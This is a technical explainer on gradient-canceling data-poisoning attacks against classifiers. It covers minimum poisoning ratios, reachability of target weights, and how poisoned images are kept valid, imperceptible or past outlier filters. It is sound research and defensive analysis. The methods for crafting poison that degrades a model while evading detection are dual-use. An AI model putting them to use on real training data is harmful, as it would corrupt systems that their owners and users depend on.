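Lu and colleagues keep the labels fixed, although the objective would allow the attacker to change them too. Class labels are discrete, so a label can't be moved slightly from "cat" towards "dog", and the objective has no derivative with respect to it. Koh and colleagues kept the labels fixed in their influence attack for the same reason.

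For a two-class linear classifier, this restriction may not limit the attacker. If the model has no separate bias term, its loss depends only on the product of the label (+1 or −1) and the input, so a point x labelled +1 has the same effect as −x labelled −1. An attacker who can move inputs anywhere can therefore replicate any label change by negating the input. This doesn't work with valid images, because pixel values can't be negative.

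In regression, fixing y can severely limit the attack. If the ten poisoned points must keep y = 1 or y = −1 from the clean data, none can have a gradient above 0.25 at w = −1, whatever its x, so the residual can't get closer to zero than −1.975. The attack moves the points to x = −0.5 (where y = 1) or x = 0.5 (where y = −1) and stops. Retraining on the result gives w = 95/102.5, or about 0.93, which is close to the clean model.

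The attacker could have done much more damage by placing all ten points at x = −10 with y = 1. Retraining would then give (100 − 100)/(100 + 1,000) = 0, a model that predicts zero for every input. Gradient canceling rejects this poison because the residual at w = −1 is −11, far worse than −1.975. If the target were w = 0, the same points would cancel the gradient exactly. The objective measures the gradient imbalance only at the target weights, so when poisoning cannot produce those weights, a smaller imbalance may not mean more damage.

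### Building the poison one point at a time

Lu and colleagues also describe a way to keep the convex version of the problem, using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It builds up a weighted distribution instead of moving a fixed set of points. In each round, the attacker looks for the example whose gradient points most strongly against the current residual, which means minimising

r · ∇_w ℓ(z; w) over all allowed examples z.

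The attacker gives this example a share η of the total weight and scales the existing weights by 1 − η. A typical choice in round t is η = 2/(t + 2), which shrinks each round. A distribution that starts from one point contains at most t + 1 different points after t rounds.

For the regression with ε_d = 1, the attacker limits x to between −4 and 4 and y to between −9 and 9, because otherwise the search for the best new example would diverge. The attacker starts with all the poison weight on the clean point (1, 1), which has gradient −2, so the residual is −4. The best addition is (4, −9) or its mirror image, with gradient 20. The attacker computes the new point's share exactly instead of using the standard schedule, and gives it 2/11 of the weight. The average poison gradient becomes (9/11) · (−2) + (2/11) · 20 = 2, which cancels the clean gradient of −2.

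Unlike the one-point-at-a-time attack by Suya and colleagues, the Frank–Wolfe version works at the fixed target w and never retrains.

Lu and colleagues had two reasons for not using it. For a neural network, finding the best new example is a non-convex problem that would have to be solved in every round. The method also produces a weight for each example, but an attacker has to upload whole examples. In the regression, a weight of 2/11 on (4, −9) means 18.18 copies among 100 poisoned points. Rounding to 18 does little harm here, since retraining gives −0.991 instead of −1. In general, though, the attacker would have to draw a random sample from the weighted examples, and its gradient would only approximately balance the clean one. Moving a fixed number of equally weighted points avoids the sampling step.

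The attacker could also learn a single transformation that turns clean examples into poisoned ones. This means optimising the transformation's parameters instead of the individual inputs, much as TGDA does with its second network.

### When a zero gradient is not enough

In the regression, canceling the gradient at the target parameters guaranteed that they were the only minimum of the loss, as it does for any strictly convex loss. A network with two weights shows how this guarantee fails without convexity.

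Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it predicts abx. The clean data is the same, and the target is a = b = 0, which predicts zero for every input. The gradient with respect to a contains a factor of b, and the gradient with respect to b contains a factor of a, so both are zero at the target whatever the data. Gradient canceling would therefore appear to succeed completely without any poison.

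Retraining would almost never produce this target. On the clean data the loss is ½(1 − ab)², which falls if a and b increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the target is a saddle point. Starting from small random weights such as a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, training moves away from zero and settles where ab = 1, the correct model.

Retraining can also miss a target that is a true minimum by ending at a different minimum. Sometimes this doesn't matter to the attacker, because both minima give the same predictions. For example, if the attacker aims for a = 1 and b = −1 and adds the ten copies of (4, −9), training may end at a = −1 and b = 1 instead. Large networks have many such equivalent settings, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

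The attacker is worse off if the other minimum is a good model. A large network may be flexible enough to fit both the clean examples and the poison with other parameters, at a much lower total loss than at w. The objective doesn't rule this out, because it depends only on the slope of the loss at w.

In *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues agree that their condition is necessary and sufficient for convex models but only necessary for neural networks. They argue that computing a condition that is also sufficient would be infeasible, so any practical attack would have to use something like a zero gradient.

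Whether the attack works on a neural network therefore has to be tested experimentally, so Lu and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1.29 poisoned images per clean one. Its accuracy fell by 19.98 percentage points, compared with 21.69 for the target model. This similar drop doesn't establish that retraining reached w, since very different weights can have similar accuracy.

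They retrain from the same random seed for every attack they compare, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the damage varies between training runs. Unlike gradient canceling, *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) builds in a margin for this variation. It takes a model trained on the current poison, searches the nearby weights for those at which the poison works least well, and improves the poison for that worst case. Retraining may then end at any of those nearby weights and still give a damaged model. The search covers only one architecture, but the poison also worked better when the victim used a different one.

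The attack in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* uses no target. It differentiates through the training run, recomputing most intermediate states instead of storing them. In the CIFAR-10 test where gradient canceling reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, this attack reduced it from 92% to 78%. Much stronger poison therefore existed within the same budget and pixel limits. The comparison doesn't show why gradient canceling did worse. Possible causes include a badly chosen target, an incomplete search over the inputs and retraining that ended far from w.

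## How much poisoned data does a given target need?

For most bad targets, there is a smallest poisoning ratio below which no poison can make the total gradient zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu found an exact formula for this ratio for a two-class linear classifier with unrestricted inputs, and evaluating it takes a single gradient calculation on the clean data. For neural networks, the formula gives only a lower bound. Poison below the threshold can't produce the target exactly, but it can still do most of the damage the target would.

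### Reachable targets

Lu and colleagues call target parameters w reachable at a poisoned share λ if some admissible poison makes the average gradient over the mixed data zero at w.

Let G be the set of average gradients that admissible poison can have at w. For any point of G the attacker picks, the gradient of the mixed data lies a fraction λ of the way along the straight line from g(μ) to that point. The possible gradients of the mixed data therefore form a copy of G, shrunk towards g(μ) by the factor λ. The target is reachable exactly when this copy contains zero.

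With no poison, the copy is the single point g(μ), and with total replacement (λ = 1) it is the whole of G. The copy grows as λ increases from 0 to 1, so a target reachable with some amount of poison stays reachable with more. If zero lies outside G, the attacker cannot produce w with any allowed training set, even one made entirely of poison.

In the one-weight regression with fixed labels, the clean gradient at the target w = −1 was −2, and no poisoned point could have a gradient above 0.25. Canceling the −2 therefore takes at least 2/0.25 = 8 poisoned points per clean point, so the poisoned share λ of the training data must be at least 8/9. Eight per clean point is also enough, since retraining on 100 clean points and 800 copies of x = −0.5, y = 1 gives w = (100 − 400)/(100 + 200) = −1.

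When a model has thousands of weights, G is a region in a space of thousands of dimensions, and it is usually hard to tell whether G contains the point the attacker needs. This is much easier to check for linear classifiers, because only one direction matters.

### The threshold for logistic regression

Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and let x stand for an input already multiplied by its label. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−w·x)), and its gradient is

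g(x) = −x / (1 + exp(w·x)).

The number t = w·x is the margin. It is positive if the target model classifies the example correctly, and it increases with the model's confidence.

The gradient has to balance in every coordinate. Taking the inner product of the balance equation with w reduces this to a single condition that any successful poison must satisfy:

⟨w, g(μ)⟩ + ε_d ⟨w, g(ν)⟩ = 0.

The first term is fixed. A poisoned point with margin t contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the second inner product. If t is negative, the contribution is positive and can be as large as the attacker likes. If t is positive, the contribution is negative, but its size is limited because the exponential soon outgrows t:

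| Margin t | 0.5 | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t/(1 + eᵗ) | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.033 | 0.0005 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − 1)eᵗ = 1 at the peak, and the height of the peak is t − 1. Lambert's function W(a) is the number that gives a when multiplied by its own exponential, so the height is W(1/e), or about 0.278. No poisoned point can contribute less than −0.278, and neither can the average of any number of them. The balance therefore requires ε_d to be at least

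τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.278, 0).

The inner product ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights grow in proportion. It is positive for a target that is confidently wrong about many clean examples, because smaller weights would reduce the loss on those examples. The poison has to push equally hard towards larger weights. Examples that the target classifies correctly push in that direction only weakly, because scaling the weights hardly changes the margin when the target is barely confident, and the loss is already close to zero when it is very confident.

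This ratio is also sufficient for an attacker who can use any input. Lu and colleagues prove this by putting all the poison at a single point, x = α g(μ). The gradient there points opposite to the clean gradient, so the attacker only has to choose α to give it the right length. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is positive, a suitable α exists exactly when ε_d ≥ τ; if ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is zero or negative, any positive ε_d works. Restricting the inputs can only increase the amount of poison needed, so τ is still a lower bound for images with bounded pixels, though the attack may need far more.

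Other classification losses also have thresholds. The same calculation gives a limit of −1 per point for the hinge loss of a support vector machine, and −1/e, or about −0.37, for the exponential loss used in boosting.

Least-squares regression has no such limit if the attacker can choose y freely, so any positive ratio is enough. A poisoned point contributes t(t − y), which the attacker can make as negative as they want by choosing a positive t and a large enough y.

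Suya and colleagues derived a minimum number of poisoned examples by comparing the target with a rival model, and their bound leads to the same threshold. If the rival is the target with every weight reduced by a tiny fraction δ, its total loss on n clean examples is lower than the target's by about δn⟨w, g(μ)⟩. Each poisoned example can offset at most about 0.278δ of that difference. Dividing the difference by this maximum gives a minimum of nτ poisoned examples.

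Their version covers any rival, but Suya and colleagues could not compute it for logistic regression, because it requires the largest loss difference over all inputs, which their search could only approximate. For support vector machines, they compared the minimum with the number of points their attack used. For one target, which misclassified an entire group of people in the income dataset Adult, the minimum was 1,667 points and the attack used 1,866, so it was close to optimal. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, the attack used about twice the minimum for all three targets, for example 169 points against 83. Either the attack used more points than it needed there, or the calculated minimum was too low.

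### The three-point example

The dataset of three examples shows the threshold at work. It has (1, 1) and (−1, 1) labelled plus and (0, 1) labelled minus, and clean training gives the weights (0, ln 2). Suppose the attacker wants twice those weights, (0, 2 ln 2), or about (0, 1.39). At that target, the three gradients are (−0.2, −0.2), (0.2, −0.2) and (0, 0.8), which add up to (0, 0.4). Their average has an inner product with w of 0.4 × 1.39/3, or about 0.185. Dividing by 0.278 gives τ ≈ 0.66. (Lu and colleagues round an intermediate factor and get 0.67.)

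For three clean examples, that ratio amounts to 1.99 poisoned ones, so one is too few and two are just enough. Two copies of (0, 1) labelled plus work because each has gradient (0, −0.2). We can check the result by counting labels: the dataset now has four pluses and one minus, and the second weight acts as a bias term that settles at the log odds, ln 4 = 2 ln 2.

One poisoned example isn't enough, even if it is more extreme. At (0, 1) it supplies 0.2 of the 0.4 needed, but at (0, 2) it supplies only 0.12, and at (0, 3) 0.05. The target is more confident about the farther points, so their gradients are smaller.

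For the clean solution, (0, ln 2), the gradient is already zero, so the attacker needs no poison. Half the clean solution, the harmless target that needed a point at −24, also has τ = 0, although it does need some poison. The clean data push the weights up from there, so the poison has to push them down. An example that the target misclassifies can push them down arbitrarily hard if it lies far enough away, so any positive ratio of poison is enough.

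Lu and colleagues ran gradient canceling on this dataset with a ratio of 0.52. With twice the clean solution as the target, the loss never reached zero at any step size they tried. They then divided the target by 1.1, which lowered τ to about 0.51, just under the budget. The loss went to zero immediately, without their having to tune the step size.

### Shrinking the target

Scaling down a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions, because they depend only on the sign of w·x (or, with several classes, on which class has the highest score). But the training loss also depends on the model's confidence, so scaling changes the threshold.

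Halving the weights w reduces a positive threshold τ by at least half. The formula for τ multiplies w by the clean gradient at w, so halving w would by itself halve the product. Because the clean loss is convex, its slope along the line from zero to w can only fall or stay the same as the weights shrink. The threshold approaches zero as the weights do.

With unrestricted inputs, an attacker with any budget can therefore reach a classifier that gets every example wrong, as long as the classifier's confidence is low enough. At the threshold, the poisoned point has a margin of about 1.28 regardless of the size of w, so a target w ten times smaller needs an input ten times larger in the same direction.

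Statisticians call this weakness implosion. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (Chi and Scott, 2011) explains that outliers in logistic regression pull the coefficients towards zero, although people usually associate outliers with inflated coefficients. It cites a 2002 result by Croux and colleagues that, with p input variables, 2p outliers are enough to make the coefficients as small as one likes. That number doesn't depend on the size of the clean dataset, so the ratio of outliers to clean data needed for implosion falls as the dataset grows.

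In Lu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, halving the target from w to w/2 increased the accuracy drop at every budget. The last three columns give the drop in percentage points, first for w and then for w/2.

| Model | τ for w | τ for w/2 | ε_d = 0.03 | ε_d = 0.1 | ε_d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.54 | 22.97 → 44.11 | 63.83 → 67.22 | 67.01 → 79.55 |
| Fully connected network | 2.48 | 1.41 | 6.10 → 9.29 | 9.77 → 11.01 | 12.05 → 15.33 |
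| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.42 | 9.55 → 12.03 | 20.10 → 21.55 | 23.80 → 24.56 |

Halving the target helped most for logistic regression at a ratio of 0.03, but that ratio is far below both thresholds, so even the halved target was unreachable. The fully connected network's threshold fell by less than half, which is impossible for a linear model but can happen in a network because its loss isn't convex.

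The same trade-off appears in machine teaching, where a teacher designs a whole training set to produce a chosen model. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) worked out the smallest such set when training penalises large weights. The teacher has to overcome this penalty but has no clean data to overcome. For logistic regression without a bias term, the number of examples needed is the penalty's strength times the squared length of the weights, divided by the same constant 0.278 and rounded up. If the product is 10, the teacher needs 36 examples. A support vector machine needs 10, because each example can offset up to 1, and regularised least squares needs one.

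If the teacher cares only about the decision boundary, one example is enough for either classifier, because the teacher can choose small weights that give the same boundary. An attacker who wants wrong predictions doesn't need exact weights either, so a threshold computed for one particular w can greatly overstate how much poison the attacker needs.

### More classes and neural networks

With more than two classes, the model has a weight vector for each class and trains with the cross-entropy loss, the usual extension of the logistic loss. Lu and colleagues use the same inner product and get

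τ(c) = max(⟨W, G(μ)⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0),

where c is the number of classes. In the numerator, W is the matrix of target weights and G(μ) is the clean gradient with respect to it. In the denominator, W is Lambert's function again.

Other things being equal, more classes lower the minimum, because the denominator grows from 0.278 with two classes to about 1.10 with ten and 3.15 with two hundred. A poisoned example contributes most when its label leads all the other classes by the same amount. Its contribution is then that lead times the total probability left on the other classes. A lead of 2.1 leaves 11% on the wrong class when there are two classes, but 52% spread over nine wrong classes when there are ten, so the example pushes much harder towards larger weights.

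With more than two classes, the τ(c) condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. The full condition compares two square matrices with a row and a column for each class, but the formula for τ(c) uses only the sum of their diagonal entries. Poisoned data can therefore balance that sum without canceling the whole gradient.

For a neural network, Lu and colleagues apply the argument to the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. The bound still holds, but it gives even less assurance that suitable poison exists, because the gradients of the earlier layers also have to cancel and real inputs may not be able to produce every combination of features. Lu and colleagues mention, but don't explore, that taking inner products with other matrices would give further necessary conditions and might raise the minimum.

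### Testing the threshold

The first tests used problems with two classes, where the theory is exact. One dataset represented the logical OR function, repeating each of its four input combinations 50 times with a little noise. Logistic regression trained on this dataset gets every example right. Lu and colleagues chose a grid of target weights that get every example wrong, computed τ for each, and ran gradient canceling with different amounts of poison. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the ratio of poisoned to clean data reached τ.

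Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 synthetic points with ten features and on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. Once the ratio passed τ, the attack lowered accuracy about as much as overwriting the weights directly. The threshold became a less precise guide as the number of dimensions increased. They think this is mostly because gradient canceling converges less easily, so it needs more poison than the theory requires.

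One set of experiments on the ten-class MNIST models fixed the ratio at 1 and varied how far GradPC had moved the target. Another kept the target fixed and varied the ratio. When the ratio was below the reported threshold, the total gradient shrank at first, then levelled off above zero. It levelled off at a higher value when the ratio was further below the threshold.

These runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because the reported thresholds are not the proved ones. For every model, including those with 10 or 200 classes, Lu and colleagues report τ(2), which uses the two-class constant, because they found it much more indicative than τ(c). The theory for c classes proves only the smaller number. Rescaling their figures gives:

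| Model | Dataset | Classes | τ(2), reported | τ(c), proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 10 | 1.15 | 0.29 |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 10 | 2.48 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 10 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-34 | TinyImageNet | 200 | 1.08 | 0.10 |

The larger number, τ(2), is still a useful predictor. When Lu and colleagues set the ratio to τ(2), the accuracy drop after retraining came within two points of the target's own drop for all five models. But the theory doesn't rule out exact cancellation when the ratio is between τ(c) and τ(2), so if a run stalls there, suitable poison may still exist.

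One of their own experiments suggests that this happens. TGDA produced a logistic-regression model with a ratio of 1, but the model's τ(2) is 2.33. A ratio of 1 was evidently enough to produce the model, unless TGDA's training stopped well short of a stationary point. The model's τ(10) is about 0.59, which is below 1 and so consistent with how it was produced. When gradient canceling targeted this model with the same budget, it did less damage than TGDA. The shortfall looks like a failure of the search, since TGDA had already found better poison.

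### Damage below the threshold

The threshold is the amount of poisoned data needed to reach one set of weights exactly, which an attacker rarely needs to do. For the MNIST logistic-regression target, a poisoning ratio of 0.1 is below even the proved minimum of 0.29, but the attack still lowered the model's accuracy by 63.83 points, compared with 70.87 points at the target weights. On this model, the accuracy loss rises quickly at small ratios and then flattens out, with no jump at either threshold.

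An attacker who only wants low accuracy can aim for whichever sufficiently bad model has the lowest threshold, and a shrunken copy of the original target may have a much lower one. Lu and colleagues also give a broader definition of success, in which the attacker specifies a set of bad models and the attack succeeds if any of them is reachable. But they add, crediting a reviewer, that searching such a set may be computationally infeasible if it is too ambitious. A defender therefore can't infer much from a high τ for one target about how much damage a small budget can do.

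The threshold is also a poor guide to success in targeted attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used τ to estimate how hard each test image is to attack. They moved a clean CIFAR-10 model's weights along a single gradient until the model gave the chosen image the wrong label, then computed τ for the resulting model. This took about 30 seconds per image for all nine possible wrong labels, while a single attack with retraining took up to 1 hour 40 minutes.

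For each of the ten true classes, they compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels to induce. The average thresholds ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0034, all well below the attack's 1% budget. Success rates still ranged from 57% to 99%, so a budget above τ didn't ensure success. τ was better at ranking the labels by difficulty. The harder label had the higher average threshold in eight of the ten classes, although thresholds varied much more between individual images than between these averages. Their printed formula has W(c − 1/e) in place of W((c − 1)/e), which would make every score about a third lower but wouldn't affect the ranking.

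Adding more poison also had a limited effect on the hardest images, the ten that clean models classified most reliably throughout training. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on these images only from 64% to 73%, so something other than the amount of poison was limiting the attacks. The poisoned images could differ only imperceptibly from clean ones, a constraint that is not reflected in τ.

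### Bounds on harm

Other recent theoretical work has mostly studied how much harm a given budget can do, without fixing a target model. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, analysed the best possible attack on linear classifiers when each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They proved that poisoning does little damage if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. This largely explains why the same attacks ruin linear models on some benchmark datasets and barely affect them on others. The size of the permitted set limits how much each poisoned example can influence training, which is also why it matters to τ.

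*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that for any learning algorithm, there is some data distribution on which an attacker who controls a fraction η of the data can raise the error by at least a constant times √(dη). Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If d is fixed, cutting η to a quarter only halves this guaranteed harm. The bound is for the worst-case distribution, so a particular dataset may be much safer. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) instead computes upper and lower bounds on how robust a linear classifier is to a targeted attack on a given dataset.

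Even least squares, which has no threshold when the attacker is unrestricted, becomes harder to damage when the inputs are limited. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies regression that predicts a number's position in a sorted list, where the poison can only be integers from a fixed range. The attacker can't choose y freely, because y is the number's position in the list. The paper derives an upper limit on the error that poisoning can cause. In tests on synthetic data with 10% poison, an attack reached more than 91% of that limit on average, so the limit is close to the real worst case. The gap between the attack and the limit was larger when the range was narrow, because the calculation allows the attacker to repeat numbers and the real setting does not.

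## How are poisoned inputs kept valid and close to real data?

The gradient-canceling objective doesn't require poisoned inputs to look like real data. With a small poisoning budget, the search tends towards extreme inputs, such as images with pixel values that no image file can store. The attacker therefore either moves each input back into an allowed set after every step or adds a penalty for straying from it. Both methods usually reduce the damage, and some constraints make a given set of target parameters impossible to reach.

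### Why small budgets need extreme inputs

The poison gradient has to be 1/ε_d times as long as the clean gradient, or about 33 times as long at ε_d = 0.03. In a linear classifier, that length has to come from the inputs. The two-class logistic gradient is −x/(1 + exp(w·x)), which is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 0. No example can have a gradient longer than its own input, so at least one poisoned input must satisfy

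‖x‖ ≥ ‖g(μ)‖ / ε_d.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so its length is at most √784 = 28. A typical digit has a length of about 9. If the clean gradient at the target is longer than 0.84, valid images can't cancel it at ε_d = 0.03, because they would need a length greater than 0.84/0.03 = 28.

Deep networks have no such simple limit, and how far poisoned inputs drift from real data varies. Lu and colleagues studied frozen feature extractors, where only a small final classifier is trained. Without a constraint, the poisoned images looked like noise, with values about 100 times larger than those of clean images at ε_d = 0.03 and about 5 times larger at ε_d = 1. When the attack targeted a whole network, the poisoned images stayed recognisable even without a constraint.

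An attacker may not be able to find inputs that produce some of the gradients they want. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a study of privacy-preserving training, describes a gradient-canceling attack that worked when the researchers inserted gradients directly. None of the three kinds of input they constructed reproduced the attack.

### Clipping to a valid range

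For pixels between 0 and 1, the projection step changes each pixel value x_i to

min(max(x_i, 0), 1).

This gives the nearest valid image because the squared distance is a sum over pixels, so the attacker can minimise each term separately.

The allowed values depend on the data. In the text datasets that Koh and colleagues attacked, the inputs are word counts, which must be whole numbers. The range can also differ between input coordinates. In one experiment on features from a pre-trained network, Suya and colleagues limited each feature to values between its minimum and maximum in the clean data. On MNIST, a rule like this would keep some border pixels black, because they are black in every training image, while the range from 0 to 1 would allow the attacker to turn them white.

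Lu and colleagues measured how much clipping weakens the attack on MNIST. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, first without clipping and then with it.

| Model | ε_d = 0.03 | ε_d = 0.1 | ε_d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 → 11.28 | 63.83 → 26.77 | 67.01 → 28.99 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 → 3.25 | 9.77 → 5.10 | 12.05 → 6.53 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 → 5.87 | 20.10 → 12.50 | 23.80 → 13.32 |

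(Their main results give the first figure as 22.97, so one of the two is probably a typing error.)

Clipping reduced the damage by 38% to 58%. At ε_d = 0.03, the clipped attack still harmed all three models more than TGDA did.

Surprisingly, adding more poison didn't reduce how much clipping weakened the attack. At ε_d = 1, the poison gradient only has to be as large as the clean gradient, so the attack should rely less on extreme inputs. Clipping still removed at least 44% of the damage to every model. For logistic regression, increasing the clipped poison tenfold, from ε_d = 0.1 to 1, added only 2.22 points of damage. This may be because no set of valid images can produce the target at these ratios, even though unrestricted inputs could.

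### How a limit creates a threshold

In the one-weight regression with 100 clean points and target w = −1, for example, any positive amount of poison can cancel the clean gradient of −2 if x and y have no limits.

Suppose labels must now lie between −1 and 1. A poisoned point's gradient at the target is −x² − xy. For any x, the most useful label is 1 or −1, whichever has the opposite sign to x, which makes the gradient |x| − x². This is at most 0.25, the same limit as when every label was fixed at 1 or −1, so the minimum ε_d is again 2/0.25 = 8.

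If the cap is |y| ≤ c, the largest gradient is c²/4 and the minimum ratio is 8/c².

| Largest allowed label, c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ε_d | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.03 |

At a 3% budget, the attacker needs labels about 16 times larger than any in the clean data. This calculation is a special case of the reachability condition that Lu and colleagues proved for linear models. The condition depends on the most useful point in the set of poisoned points the attacker is allowed to use.

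Limiting only the inputs would not create a threshold here. For example, the point x = 1, y = −21 has gradient 20, and retraining with ten copies of it gives (100 − 210)/(100 + 10) = −1.

Nor does the label cap protect the model from less ambitious targets. For a target w = −s, the same calculation gives a minimum ratio of 4s(1 + s), which is just under 0.03 when s = 0.0074. Three poisoned points at x = 67, y = −1 are enough to produce roughly this model:

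w = (100 − 201) / (100 + 13,467) ≈ −0.0074.

The model now gives every prediction the wrong sign, even though every label is within the cap, because the poisoned inputs have extreme values instead. If the inputs must also lie between −1 and 1, three poisoned points can't push w below 97/103, or about 0.94, so protecting this model takes both limits.

The timing of the clipping can matter too. Suppose the attacker has ten poisoned points and can change both x and y, but must keep both between −1 and 1. Clipping after every step leads to points such as (0.5, −1), and retraining gives w ≈ 0.93. If the attack instead runs without limits, it leads to points near (3.8, −9.1). Clipping these once at the end turns them into (1, −1), and retraining gives w = 90/110, or about 0.82. The second method does more damage, even though its points do nothing to cancel the gradient at w = −1. The published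 algorithm projects after every step, but Lu and colleagues say only that the clipped MNIST attack has "clipped output", which could mean either method.

### Valid images and imperceptible changes

An image can have valid pixels without resembling the original. For example, a photograph's negative replaces each pixel value x_i with 1 − x_i, which is still between 0 and 1. Clipping therefore ensures that an image file can store the result, but a person may still notice at once that it is wrong.

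An attacker who wants changes that people can't see must also limit their size. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) states this limit separately from the valid range. The data must lie in [0, 1]^d, where d is the number of input values, and the change δ to each input must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The attacker keeps a poisoned image valid and close to its original, x⁰, by clipping each pixel i to the range from max(0, x⁰_i − ε) to min(1, x⁰_i + ε). Image researchers often use ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can move only between 0.47 and 0.53 with that limit, while the valid range alone would let it become black or white.

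The L2 norm limits the total change instead. If an input x is farther than ε from x⁰, projection moves it straight back to the edge of the ball:

x ← x⁰ + ε (x − x⁰) / ‖x − x⁰‖₂.

The attacker can then clip the result to [0, 1]. Clipping never moves a pixel farther from its starting value, so the image stays inside the ball. The two norms allow different kinds of change. An L2 distance of 0.84 can come from changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.03 or from changing a single pixel by 0.84, which is easy to see.

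Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give general definitions that also cover labels. Their bounded attacker can modify up to n training examples, subject to

‖x̃ − x‖_p ≤ ε and ‖ỹ − y‖_q ≤ ν,

where x̃ and ỹ are the altered input and label. Setting ν = 0 keeps the labels fixed, and setting ε = 0 allows only label changes. Their other attacker can replace up to n examples with any points from a bounded domain, whatever the removed points looked like. Clipping to valid pixels belongs with this second, much stronger attacker. It is also harder to analyse, because any proof of safety has to allow for the worst input in the whole domain.

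Limiting poison to imperceptible changes severely restricts gradient canceling on a linear classifier. A change of at most 0.03 per pixel adds at most 0.84 to the length of an MNIST image, so a typical digit's gradient can't become longer than about 10. If all the poison starts from such digits, it can't cancel a clean gradient longer than about 0.3 at ε_d = 0.03. The MNIST results above don't test this limit, since they required only valid pixels. An attack that obeyed it could do much less damage than the 11.28 points that clipped poison did to logistic regression. Deep networks may be more vulnerable because small input changes can alter their gradients much more.

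### Limiting the distance between datasets

The attacker can also limit how far the poisoned dataset as a whole is from the clean one. Lu and colleagues give this example of an admissible set:

Γ = {ν : W(ν, μ) ≤ δ}.

Here W is the Wasserstein distance. If each dataset is a pile of sand with a total mass of one, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is mass times the distance it moves. The resulting set is convex, as the theory of gradient canceling requires, and always contains the clean distribution.

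A Wasserstein limit applies to the average distance that points move, so individual points can still end up far from the clean data. In the one-weight regression, suppose the ten poisoned points start as five copies of each clean point, which puts them at a Wasserstein distance of zero from the clean data. With a limit of δ = 0.5, the attacker could move all ten by 0.5, or move one by 5 and leave the other nine in place. Both datasets meet the limit, but the second contains an obvious outlier. To keep every point close to the clean data, the attacker needs a separate limit for each point.

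### Penalising distance

A penalty discourages distance without forbidding it. Let μ′ be the clean images from which the poison starts. The attacker minimises

½‖g(μ) + ε_d g(ν)‖² + (β/2)‖ν − μ′‖²,

where the second term adds up the squared changes to all the poisoned images. A larger β keeps them closer to their starting points. Lu and colleagues added this term with β = 1 when they attacked classifiers built on frozen feature extractors, and clipped the images as well.

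In a related attack that matches chosen features instead of gradients, they handle the penalty with a proximal step. The attacker first takes an ordinary gradient step of size η on the main objective, ignoring the penalty, and then updates

ν ← (ν + ηβμ′) / (1 + ηβ).

This is a weighted average of the current and starting images. It comes from choosing the image u that minimises

(1/(2η))‖u − ν‖² + (β/2)‖u − μ′‖²,

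which balances staying near the result of the gradient step against returning to the start. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update.

In that attack, the step size starts at η = 0.1 and the default penalty is β = 0.25, so ηβ = 0.025 and each proximal step at first moves an image about 2.4% of the way back towards its original. If a gradient step moves a pixel from its original value of 0.2 to 1.5, the proximal step brings it back only to about 1.47, which is still invalid, so the attacker also needs clipping.

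The pull accumulates over many steps. The process stops changing the images when

β(ν − μ′) = −∇F(ν),

where F is the main objective without the penalty. The left side is the pull towards the originals, and the right side is the push towards better cancellation. If the poison canceled the clean gradient exactly, ∇F would be zero and only the pull would remain, so the images would start to move back. With any positive β, the process therefore can't settle on poison that cancels exactly, unless the starting images already do so. A hard limit doesn't have this effect, because the attacker can keep an exact solution that lies inside the allowed set.

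### Constraints based on outlier filters

Developers often remove unusual training examples automatically, and an attacker can treat the filter's rule as a constraint. Koh and colleagues describe filters that give each example a score for how unusual it is and keep those below a threshold. One rule uses the distance from the class average, or centroid. If c_y is the centroid of class y, the filter keeps an example (x, y) when

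‖x − c_y‖₂ < r_y.

The developer chooses the radius r_y to remove a fixed share of each class, such as the 5% farthest from the class centroid. The examples that pass form the feasible set. The developer computes the centroids from the clean and poisoned data together, so the poison can shift the feasible set slightly.

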